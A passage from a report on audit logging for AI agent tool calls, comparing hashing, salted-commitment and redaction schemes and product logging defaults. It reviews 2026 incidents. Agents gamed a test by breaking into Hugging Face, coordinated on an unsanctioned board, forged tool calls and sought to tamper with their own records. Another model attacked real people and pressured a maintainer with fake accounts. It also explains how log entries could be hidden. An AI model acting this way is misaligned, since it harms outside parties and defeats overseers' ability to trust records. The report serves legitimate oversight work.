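  "parent_record_id": "e20f...7b35",
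  "prev_hash": "91d7...08be",
  "content_fingerprint": "c3a8...77f2"
}
```

The parameters hash has no salt or key, so it is the same plain hash as in the clinic's original record. Sharif requires canonical JSON for the hash chain but doesn't specify how to write out the parameters before hashing them, so an auditor's hash of the original booking might not match the one in the record. The format also has no standard field for the person who made the request, so receptionist 12 is no longer in the record.

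Other fields can reveal what the hash is supposed to hide. In Sharif's sample log, an agent transfers £500. The payment's parameters appear only as a hash, but the previous record shows the amount in plain text as an estimated cost. The format also has a free-text field for error messages. If the booking tool returned "patient 00482913 not found", that field would expose the patient number.

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, also uses plain SHA-256 hashes. A receipt here is a signed record of one tool call, with a hash of the input and a hash of the output. The agent signs it, and the caller that delegated the task can sign the same record. Before signing, the caller can hash the input it sent and check that the result matches, so it can confirm what it asked for without putting the content in the receipt.

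xkumakichi specifies exactly what to hash. The agent hashes text as it stands, converts structured data to canonical JSON first, and treats missing input as an empty string. Two organizations that handle the same data will then produce the same hash, which lets them compare receipts. It also lets anyone who holds receipts from both organizations see which ones share an input.

The hash of an empty string is always the same, so anyone can tell from a receipt that a call had no input or no output. xkumakichi intended this because it gives a failed call a fixed value that others can check. The sample records in Sharif's and Kamimura's drafts happen to use the first digits of that hash as placeholders.

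Some older software shortened XAIP hashes to 16 hexadecimal digits. xkumakichi now forbids this because someone could find two inputs with the same short hash after about 2^32 attempts. Full-length hashes make a receipt better evidence of what the input was, but they don't make a predictable input harder to guess.

Besides the parameters hash, Sharif's format has an optional content fingerprint, a plain hash of everything about an action, including its input, output and any reasoning. Sharif writes that the fingerprint "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". Writing about the same hash function, xkumakichi warns that "a verifier holding a candidate value can always test it against the hash", so hashing does not make guessable values private.

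xkumakichi is right. Sharif's statement is true only in the sense that nobody can calculate the content from the hash alone, but a log reader who can guess the content doesn't need to. The Australian Bureau of Statistics made much the same promise about hashed names, and it was wrong for the same reason.

The fingerprint's purpose also undermines the claim. Sharif wants it to prove, even after the operator erases particular content, that the content existed. To use it as proof, someone has to hash a copy of the content and compare the result with the fingerprint, which is also how anyone would test a guess about the content.

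The content behind the fingerprint will often be harder to guess than the content behind the parameters hash, because it can also include a long, unpredictable passage of reasoning. A booking with no recorded reasoning and the one-word result "booked" would have little of that protection. Sharif could have said that the fingerprint hides unpredictable content from people who don't have a copy.

xkumakichi is open about the weakness but offers no way around it. The format has no salted option, and a clinic can't add a salt of its own because the rules fix exactly what goes into the hash. Designers who take the warning seriously have to keep the receipts away from anyone who could guess the inputs, or choose another format.

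### What remains after an erasure

Of the six drafts, only Sharif's has a detailed procedure for deleting a record. When a patient asks for erasure, the clinic replaces the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original identifier, the time and the link to the previous record, but not the parameters hash. The tombstone also gives the type of action, the reason for the deletion and the date of the deletion.

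Deleting the content breaks the hash chain, so Sharif also stores the original record's hash in the tombstone to let software checking the chain accept the break. The tombstone should also keep the content fingerprint if the record had one.

Sharif writes that this removes all personal data from the record. But the fingerprint of a guessable booking would probably still be personal data under EU law, because the clinic could recompute it. Sharif seems to accept this elsewhere in the draft, telling organizations to find the records that contain personal data "even in hashed form" and replace them within 30 days.

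Each record in the format can already include a nonce, a value of at least 128 random bits that lets software detect repeated records. If the fingerprint covered the nonce as well as the content, nobody could test a guess at the content once the clinic had destroyed every copy of the nonce. But using the fingerprint as proof would also require the nonce, so the clinic would have to choose between proof and erasure for each record.

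Tombstones also make integrity harder to check. The old signature remains but no longer matches the record's contents, and Sharif explains how software can accept the broken chain but not how it can accept the failed signature. In a log without signatures, someone with edit access could hide an embarrassing record and still have the chain pass inspection by replacing the record with a tombstone, copying the expected hash from the next record and giving a patient's request as the reason. Sharif recommends keeping a second, append-only copy controlled by a different party, which would expose the change if that party also kept evidence of genuine erasure requests.

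The clinic may have to replace several records for one booking. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before an action that changes outside data and expects another after it, with the same details in both. The tool's response has its own record and hash. Sharif also allows exports to spreadsheets and standard system logs, and a tombstone in the main log doesn't change those copies.

### Separate salts and a Merkle tree

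Farley's format, Acta Signed Receipts, records decisions about whether an agent may use a tool. A basic receipt holds the tool's name, the decision, a hash of the policy in force and a signature, but nothing about the arguments passed to the tool. Farley forbids raw prompts, tool arguments and access keys in receipts.

An optional commitment mode lets the receipt prove the content of hidden fields. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. Farley's examples of hidden fields are the action and the person or organization behind it, but a field can hold any JSON value, so the clinic could use the same method for its arguments:

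1. The clinic generates a fresh random salt for each of the four fields. Farley requires at least 16 bytes and recommends 32.
2. For each field, it writes the name, salt and value in canonical JSON, adds a zero byte at the front and hashes the result.
3. It sorts the four hashes by field name.
4. It joins the hashes for the date and department, adds a byte with the value one at the front and hashes the result. It does the same for the note and patient number.
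5. It joins those two new hashes and hashes them in the same way to get the root.
6. It puts the root in the receipt and signs the receipt.

```
root, stored in the receipt
├── combined hash
│   ├── date, with its salt
│   └── department, with its salt
└── combined hash
    ├── note, with its salt
    └── patient number, with its salt
```

The clinic's receipt, with invented and shortened values, would then be:

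```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "book_appointment",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:77c1...e90d",
    "committed_fields_root": "a94f...3d06",
    "issued_at": "2026-11-09T10:14:32.000Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Qm2Vd9Kx4Tb"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7Qm2Vd9Kx4Tb",
    "sig": "0f6b...b27c"
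  }
}
```

The receipt omits the salts, which, unlike those in a password file, stay secret until the clinic decides to reveal a field. A log reader who correctly guesses "oncology" can't confirm it without also guessing at least 128 random bits. Two bookings for the same patient have unrelated roots, so a log reader can't use the roots to follow that patient through the log.

Suppose an auditor needs to know which department the agent booked. The clinic reveals the field's name, value and salt, and its position among the four fields. It also supplies two hashes from the tree, one for the date and one for the note and patient number combined. The auditor hashes the department with its salt, combines the result with the other hashes in order, and compares the final value with the root in the signed receipt. If they match, the department was part of the receipt when the clinic signed it. The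 date's hash includes a salt that the auditor doesn't have, so the auditor can't use it to guess the date.

This is selective disclosure, which means revealing chosen fields of a record with proof that they belong to it. The proof stays short even for large records. It needs two hashes from the tree for a record with four fields, and at most ten for one with a thousand.

The zero and one bytes at the front stop anyone from passing off a combined hash as a field. Each field's hash also covers its name, so the clinic can't commit to a value under one name and later present it under another. Farley also warns about a likely programming mistake. Some software pads the tree until the number of fields is a power of two. In a five-field receipt, the last field's proof needs only one hash from the tree, but such software would require three and reject a valid proof.

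Farley does not specify where the clinic should keep the salts or for how long, even though nobody can check a hidden field without its salt. Instead of storing every salt, the clinic may calculate them from one master secret per person, as long as erasing one person's secret doesn't affect anyone else's records. It could then answer a patient's erasure request by destroying that patient's secret and the original data, but it would also have to account for any salts it had already revealed.

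The draft postpones rules that would tie a disclosure to one recipient, set an expiry date or allow the clinic to revoke it. An auditor who learns the department and its salt can therefore pass both on, and the next person can check them just as reliably.

An older alternative, SD-JWT, also gives each field its own salted hash. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell describe it in RFC 9901, a finished IETF specification. Farley explains that SD-JWT lists the salted hashes in an array instead of combining them in a tree. The clinic's record would need four hashes instead of one root, but revealing a field would require no extra hashes. Farley recommends SD-JWT for anyone who uses JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed claims, and doesn't need a tree. A tree saves little space for a tool call with four arguments, so space alone would give the clinic little reason to prefer the unfinished draft.

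Another optional field in Acta receipts could undo this protection. To let others check data too large for a receipt, such as a tool's input or output, the issuer can add the data's size, a plain hash of it and a preview of its first 256 characters. The clinic's four arguments take 161 characters in canonical JSON, so the preview would contain the entire booking in plain text.

Farley's ban on raw arguments should rule out such a preview for tool inputs, but the field's description lists tool input as one of its uses and doesn't mention the ban. Even without the preview, a log reader could use the plain hash to test guesses about all four arguments together, despite the salts in the tree. A clinic that uses commitment mode should leave this field out for any sensitive input.

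Acta's receipt for spending decisions conflicts with the ban in a similar way, because it must include the purchase amount in readable form. But it shows only whether the agent has used a low, medium or high share of its budget, or exceeded it. A log can also protect other values by making them less precise. For example, if the clinic's booking rule depended only on whether an appointment fell within the next month, the clinic could record just that.

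### Redaction receipts and hashed prompts

Two of the drafts build on SCITT, an architecture in which an independent service registers signed statements in an append-only log and issues receipts for them. The IETF published SCITT as RFC 9943 in June 2026, but this doesn't mean the IETF endorses the drafts that use it.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the architecture to agents that make payments, sign contracts or handle regulated data. The April draft was set to expire on 15 October 2026. The agent's operator signs each record, and an outside custodian keeps the log. For every tool call, the record holds a hash of the input, a hash of the output and a note of whether the call changed anything.

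The operator also removes sensitive fields before signing and adds a redaction receipt for each one. The receipt records the field's name, the policy that required its removal, the time, and a SHA-256 hash of the original value. Emirdag doesn't specify a salt for the hash, and the receipt's definition has no field for one.

A redacted value is therefore easier to guess from a redaction receipt than from a hash of the whole booking. If the clinic redacted only the patient number, the receipt would contain a hash of that number alone, labeled with the field name and without the unpredictable note to protect it. Emirdag requires at least one redaction receipt for payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data. These are among the most sensitive actions an agent can take, and the values an operator would redact from them, such as account numbers, are often predictable.

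Emirdag writes that the hash lets authorized parties verify a redacted value while the custodian never holds the raw data. But anyone who has the hash can run this check, including the custodian. The protection comes from Emirdag's separate rule that limits log access to people with permission and a defined purpose. The draft's sections on security and privacy don't discuss guessing redacted values. Hashing each redacted field with its own random value, which the operator keeps and gives only to authorized parties, would fit Emirdag's purpose much better.

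The custodian can check the order and signatures of records without reading their contents, because the information needed for the chain is stored separately. Emirdag notes that this allows later redaction without breaking the chain. But the custodian must never delete or change a record once it is in the log, and the draft leaves erasure requests to the custodian as an operational matter. The custodian would have to work out how to satisfy both the request and this rule.

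Kamimura's draft, last updated on 24 October 2026, covers requests to generate content, such as images, and how the AI system handled them, but not refused tool calls. Each request produces an "attempt" record before any safety check begins, and a second record shows whether the system refused, generated the content or failed. The system must store a hash of the prompt, using SHA-256 or something stronger. It must not store the prompt itself, partly to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful requests.

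In a short section on dictionary attacks, Kamimura acknowledges that someone with a list of likely prompts could identify a logged prompt by comparing hashes. The draft suggests three countermeasures, none of which changes the hash: controlling who can query the records, limiting the rate of queries and keeping records for a limited time.

Access controls and rate limits work only when people have to query the operator's system. Kamimura also describes evidence packs, bundles of records that an operator can give to a regulator or an outside auditor. Anyone who has a pack can test as many prompts as they like without querying the system.

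Keeping records for less time would put fewer of them at risk, but Kamimura suggests longer retention for more demanding deployments: at least six months for a basic deployment, at least two years for a regulated one and at least five years for one that needs high assurance. A salt or key would protect guessable prompts only if it stayed secret for that whole period.

A record may also include a hash that identifies the person who made the request. Kamimura recommends using pseudonyms, keeping a separate list that links them to people, and supporting crypto-shredding, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. Crypto-shredding would work for an encrypted list of names, but a plain hash of an email address has no key to destroy. Kamimura doesn't specify whether the identity hash should use a key.

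### Keeping the full content

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead records the whole session, including messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning. The February version defines a tool call's input as the arguments in their native structure, so the clinic's record would show the patient number, department, date and note exactly as the agent sent them.

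The case for this is that investigators need content. Birkholz and colleagues compared more than ten laws and security standards and concluded that all the AI-specific ones require a record of inputs and outputs. They want investigators to be able to compare what an agent did with what its operator intended, and to notice when its visible reasoning doesn't match its actions. Investigators could use a hash of the reasoning to check that a copy is unaltered, but they couldn't find a mismatch from the hash alone.

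The AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to hold the input data behind a match. Sharif, in a compliance table, treats a hash of the input as enough, whereas Birkholz and colleagues map the requirement to readable message content. The second reading is closer to the law's wording. For other high-risk systems, either approach could be defensible.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that recorded tool inputs may contain passwords, access keys and whole files, and that recorded reasoning may include inferences about someone's health or political opinions. They say software should let operators set redaction rules and choose which kinds of entry to record. Organizations may also need to separate personal data from the rest of the log, delete it automatically and keep cryptographic commitments to it, though the draft does not define how to make those commitments. They also call for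 a log of everyone who reads the records, and note that this second log may itself contain personal data.

A signature over a whole session makes it harder to erase one person's data. If the clinic's agent handled thirty patients in a session and one of them asked for erasure, removing that patient's arguments would invalidate the signature for all thirty. The clinic could sign the edited version, but an auditor would then have to trust that nothing else had changed.

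In slides for an IETF meeting, the same group called the lack of an IETF standard for such records a gap. A companion IETF draft places the records inside vCon, a general format for storing conversations, so they can use its existing rules for redaction and signing. Other researchers have built prototypes that encrypt the full content instead of leaving it readable.

### What each format offers an auditor

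| Format | What it stores for arguments | Salted? | Who can check an argument | What an erasure leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | One hash of all parameters | No | Anyone with the log and the original parameters | A tombstone with the old record's hash and any content fingerprint |
| xkumakichi's XAIP Receipts | One hash of the input | No | Anyone with the receipt and the original input | No procedure given |
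| Farley's basic Acta receipt | Nothing, or an optional plain hash and preview | No | Anyone with the receipt and the original data, if the hash is there | No procedure given |
| Farley's commitment mode | One root covering separate fields | Yes, each field | Anyone who receives the field, its salt and its proof | No procedure given, but destroying the data and salts leaves a root that nobody can test |
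| Emirdag's SCITT profile | A hash of each tool's input, plus hashes of redacted fields | No salt specified | Anyone with the record and the original value | Left to the custodian, who may not delete records |
| Kamimura's refusal events | A hash of the prompt, with no coverage of tool calls | No salt specified | Anyone with the record and the original prompt | No procedure for the prompt's hash |
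| Birkholz and colleagues' conversation records | The arguments themselves | Not applicable | Anyone who can read the record | Automated deletion suggested, with no set procedure |

Where the table lists an unsalted hash, anyone who can check an argument can also test guesses about it. Commitment mode avoids this by letting the clinic decide who gets the salt needed to check each field, but an uncooperative clinic can then withhold the salts.

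The formats differ as much in how they record authority as in how they protect arguments. xkumakichi's receipts identify the caller and can carry its signature, although a caller that signs whatever it receives has verified nothing. Emirdag's format has optional fields for the chain of delegation and the person or organization the agent acts for. In Acta, the clinic could commit to the receptionist's identity and reveal it only if a dispute arose, which would protect the employee as well as the patient.

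An auditor also has to check whether the agent carried out an action that the log shows as permitted. Farley stresses that an "allow" decision doesn't prove the agent then used the tool. The clinic's Acta receipt shows that the agent had permission to book an appointment, but a separate receipt would have to show that the booking went through. Sharif's format can record the outcome, and for high-risk systems it links that record to the earlier decision.

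Some checks for missing records work without revealing any content. Emirdag numbers the records, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. In Kamimura's format, the number of attempts should equal the total number of refusals, completed generations and errors, and an attempt without an outcome needs an explanation. But the totals still match if someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome, or if a request was never logged.

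Similarly, a hash chain doesn't reveal when an operator has removed the latest receipts. Farley points out that all the remaining links and signatures are still valid, and the latest receipt is often the one an operator would most like to hide. To make such a removal detectable, the clinic could regularly sign the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, and send both to an outside party. If it stored these signed values beside the log, whoever deleted the receipts could delete the values too.

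## What agent products log and what incident investigators used

Few organizations use the draft formats yet, so most investigators will have to work with whatever an existing product recorded. Some products omit a tool call's arguments from the log by default, while others keep them in full. Three investigations in 2026 show which records people relied on after agents did things they should not have.

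### Four defaults for the same tool call

Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of agents, leaves the arguments out. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, audit logging is on by default and produces one record each time a tool finishes, but arguments, prompts and model responses never enter the audit log. The clinic's booking would look roughly like this, with invented values:

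```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-09T10:14:32Z",
  "level": "INFO",
  "logger_name": "audit",
  "processID": "c81e...07ba",
  "seq": 412,
  "userID": "receptionist-12",
  "agentName": "front-desk-agent",
  "tool": "book_appointment",
  "sessionID": "b771...40ac",
  "duration_ms": 340
}
```

Nothing in this record depends on the patient's details, so nobody can test a guess about the patient against it. The record still shows who asked, which tool ran and when. The `seq` number counts the events in order, so a gap suggests that a record is missing. But Solace doesn't hash or seal its records, so someone who can edit the stored log could delete one and renumber the rest. Solace leaves protection against such edits to the system that stores the log.

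Solace suggests using the user ID to answer GDPR access requests, in which people ask what data an organization holds about them. That works for receptionist 12 but not for the patient, who never used the agent. If a patient arrived for an oncology appointment that nobody had requested, the clinic could list every booking the agent made that week but would need the appointment system to find the right one.

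Solace also records refused permissions as warnings but granted ones only as debugging messages. An operator that discards debugging messages to save space would still know that the receptionist's booking went through, but not which permissions had allowed it.

The security company Zscaler offers an MCP server through which agents can manage its products. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes a log that is off by default. When it is on, each call produces two lines, one with the tool's name and arguments and one with the duration and a short summary of the result or error. Zscaler hides an argument's value if the argument's name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". Neither line includes the name of the person who made the request.

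SafeAI logs a plain hash of the content it screens. The log also omits the person, and its listed fields don't include the tool's name. It does label the kind of data detected, such as an access key or personal information, and records the policy rule that applied. An investigator could therefore find every time an agent tried to send out an access key, without seeing the keys. SafeAI deletes these records after 90 days by default.

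Sentry, a service that helps developers find faults in their software, collects the most. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, its agent integrations send it prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. An apparently older version of the same document describes the opposite default, under which Sentry received only details such as model names, tool names and running times unless the developer agreed to send personal data.

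The older version also warned that Sentry's automatic removal of sensitive data did not cover agents' inputs and outputs. The removal now covers them, but with a narrower set of rules than Sentry applies elsewhere, so that conversations stay readable. Sentry now collects more by default but also removes some of it. A team that chose its settings under the old default should check them again.

### Why redaction by field name misses secrets

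Zscaler's rule checks only the names of arguments. The clinic's arguments are called `patient_number`, `department`, `date` and `note`. None of these names contains any of the five words, so all four values would appear in the log. A password would also appear if the receptionist typed one into the note.

A field name such as "note" describes the field's purpose, but people can type anything into the field. Coding agents have the same problem with commands, because a single argument called `command` can hold a long instruction that includes an access key. Zscaler warns customers that rule descriptions, hostnames and location names are not redacted, so anything sensitive in them will reach the log.

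The rule also hides harmless values. "Keyword" contains "key", so the log would hide what an agent searched for, which an investigator may well want to know. Zscaler accepts such errors because it would rather hide too much than too little.

Sentry looks for patterns in the values themselves. With its default scrubbers on, it replaces email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens, which are strings that grant access to whoever holds them. Applied to some invented arguments, the two published rules have different gaps:

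| Argument | Zscaler's rule | Sentry's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A password in a field called `password` | Hidden | Readable |
| The same password typed into `note` | Readable | Readable |
| The daughter's email address in `note` | Readable | Hidden |
| A bearer token inside `command` | Readable | Hidden |
| A search term in `keyword` | Hidden | Readable |
| The patient number 00482913 | Readable | Readable |

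Using both rules would still leave the patient number and the password in the note readable. Neither rule could detect that a sentence about last week's scan is health information, because such sentences have no distinctive format. A language model might detect it, but it would make mistakes, and the clinic would have to run every note through it.

Where redaction happens also matters. *Data Privacy & Redaction*, from the monitoring company Dash0, warns that records from coding agents can include secrets that people paste into a session. Customers can strip content on the developer's machine, so that it never leaves, or send it to Dash0, which replaces sensitive values before storing anything. Dash0 calls the first option the strongest guarantee. The second lets Dash0 analyze the content on arrival, but customers have to trust it with the unredacted content until it replaces those values.

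Unlike a hash or a commitment, a redaction mark also can't be used to check later whether a note the clinic produces is the original, because the mark is consistent with any note.

### What Elastic searched for in 13 million tool calls

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes what one company logs about its own staff, whereas most product documentation describes what a customer could log. Elastic, which sells search and security software, records what its developers' AI coding agents do in Cursor, a programming tool. In the two months after a rollout in May, it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people. Each record can include the developer's name and email address, the machine, the tool, the full command and the file path.

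Elastic's security staff use the log to find, for example, which machines ran an agent that read a `.pem` file last week. Such files often hold access keys. They also look for commands that download a program and run it immediately. When they counted the MCP servers in use, they found more than 300, 86% of which had only one or two users. Before the log, Elastic knew only of the servers that people remembered to mention.

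Investigators could not have answered the questions about files and commands from hashed arguments. A hash lets an investigator look for one complete value, such as the exact path of a known file, but not for every path that ends in `.pem`. Keyed hashes and commitments have the same limitation. An operator could log the file's type in plain text beside a protected path, but only if it had anticipated the question.

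Elastic's first version stored everything in whatever layout Cursor supplied. The layout varied so much between events that the data was very hard to search, so Elastic copied the command, file path and tool name into separate fields.

Elastic says its log leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses, and that this made its engineers more willing to accept it. But each record also keeps the original message from Cursor in a field called `raw`, which captured new kinds of data as soon as Cursor added them. Elastic sees this as a benefit, but if an update put part of a prompt in that message, the log would collect it before anyone had decided to include it.

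At Elastic, only the small team that runs the log has full access to it. The agent fields show in detail how individual engineers work, so the company hides them from its general security roles. Before the rollout, it also told staff what it would collect and who could search the data.

The log can be incomplete even if nobody tampered with it. If the logging script fails, the agent continues and the event isn't recorded. Cursor loads the logging settings only when it starts, so the rollout looked complete for a while even though machines that hadn't restarted Cursor were recording nothing. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the script. Elastic treats a machine as suspicious if it stays active but its events stop, which requires another source of information about the machine.

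Elastic acknowledges that the log doesn't show intent, because it has no prompts or reasoning. An investigator could see that an agent read a file of access keys, but not whether the developer had asked for this or the agent had followed malicious instructions in a document. Elastic argues that incident responders most need to know what the agent did. The 2026 investigations support this for establishing what happened, but the investigators also wanted to know why.

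### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents had written before acting. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an unsanctioned message board.

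METR used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored and cared less about stealing answers.

Hugging Face had done its own investigation and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Decoder said the goal was to steal test solutions. Both motives amount to cheating and could lead an agent to the same files, so a record of actions alone may not distinguish them.

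The Decoder also reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the misbehavior began to recognize the attackers as its own agents. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Keeping full transcripts did not shorten the delay, because someone first had to know which transcripts to read.

Even these records had gaps:

- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Solace's record, which has no arguments at all, does have the time of every call.
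- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and some seemed to stop early. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- **False records.** Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately made to look like something else. The cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
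- **A late copy.** OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board much, but could not exclude it.

Hashes would have helped with only some of these problems. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board's contents to an outside party every day, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed earlier messages. A hash chain would not have exposed the false tool calls, because they were already false when they were recorded. METR could estimate the missing activity only because it had two records of the same events and could read both.

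At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the intended target was the automated scorer, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator. Some agents could edit logs in their own workspace, whereas METR used transcripts that OpenAI kept elsewhere. This is a strong practical argument for storing audit logs where the agent can't edit them.

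Logging everything can also produce more material than anyone can read reliably. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

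OpenAI decided which records METR received. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out what this selection might have missed, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board in the relevant week and found nearly 1,200. METR substantially revised its report as a result. Both searches depended on readable text.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, but readers can't check this.

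### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered its incident through its network. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*. The team could see the transfers without relying on an agent's account of its own actions.

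The transcripts then showed what the agents had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 43 runs of the test with its model Claude Mythos 5. In nine, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

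The harder question was why the model had targeted real people. In its reasoning, it had often concluded that they were simulated as part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this explanation by rerunning the model in simulated copies of the original test and asking it about the test's scope. The model again reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

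A model's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but it can't by itself establish the model's motive. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

This is also a reason to be cautious about METR's finding on motive, which relied heavily on the same kind of reasoning. METR could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers.

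To rerun an incident, investigators need a working copy of the model and the original instructions in readable form. The clinic would likewise need the text of the original request to find out whether its agent would book the wrong patient again.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a set of less serious incidents. Among other things, Claude had accessed data it was not supposed to have and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

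In one example from IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

A log without arguments would have shown only that the agent had submitted a form, not the text that made the call serious. If Anthropic had kept only a hash of that text, it could have confirmed the tip once the police supplied a copy, but it could hardly have discovered the problem from its own log.

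Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organizations and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the impact independently.

A search can miss an incident even when the transcript exists, as happened in an earlier review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The search missed another group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while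 collecting material for METR, and they included the fourth incident, which happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Anthropic relied on its own model to look for that model's misconduct, much as METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

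The first scan would have failed on hashed arguments because it looked for web addresses inside longer text. But investigators could have answered the same question without the full transcripts if a separate, readable log field had recorded the network address each tool call contacted. That field would have revealed much less than the transcripts. A list of addresses is still sensitive in some settings, for example if it shows that an employee's agent contacted a clinic.

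The fourth incident also shows the risk of short retention. Anthropic still had the transcript at least six months after the event. SafeAI's default setting would have deleted it after 90 days, and an organization that kept logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum might have deleted it too.

### What customers and outside auditors may lack

The laboratories were investigating their own tests, so they had the instructions, the arguments, the results and the model's reasoning. A company that uses an agent product may have much less. Solace's audit log omits the arguments, and a log like Elastic's omits the reasoning. If the company's contract also barred the model's provider from keeping transcripts, its own log might be the only record of what happened.

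An outside auditor also depends on what a laboratory agrees to share. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. OpenAI's agreement with METR covered fixed dates and seven questions, but not whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

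These investigations don't show that every agent's log needs full content. They concerned agents that had attacked outside systems or acted on strangers' websites, and the investigators wanted to understand the models as well as the events. If the clinic's agent booked the wrong patient, the clinic would first need to know which patient was booked, who requested it and what permission the agent acted under. To find out, it would need access to the arguments or to another system that holds the same facts, but it wouldn't need a record of the model's reasoning.

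The products' defaults also don't show what their customers keep. A Zscaler customer may never turn logging on, a Sentry customer may turn content collection off, and a Solace customer may store readable arguments in some other log. Elastic's account is more direct evidence, but it covers programmers at one security-minded company, who rarely handle anything like the clinic's patient notes.

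## Prototypes that encrypt the content and disclose parts of it

The investigators of the 2026 incidents had to read what the agents had done, and they could not have done that from a log of hashes. Encryption is a compromise between storing readable text and storing only hashes. The clinic keeps the patient number, department, date and note, but only someone with the right key can read them. It can give an auditor the key to one booking without revealing the others. Several designs from 2026 do this for AI agents, using techniques that are mostly more than twenty years old.

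### Encrypted logs before AI agents

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes how to protect a sensitive log on a computer that an attacker may later take over. The computer encrypts each entry with a different key derived from a secret. After each entry, it hashes the secret to get a new one and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over the computer finds only the current secret and can't work back to the earlier ones, so the earlier entries stay unreadable.

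A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first secret and can calculate every later key from it. To read certain entries, an investigator must ask the trusted computer for the keys to those entries. Each key also depends on the entry's type, so an investigator who misstates the type to get around a restriction receives a key that doesn't work.

Schneier and Kelsey warn that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. They add that a computer with a constant, reliable connection could send each encrypted entry to the trusted computer immediately. Many AI agents have such a connection, so the clinic might not need the changing keys.

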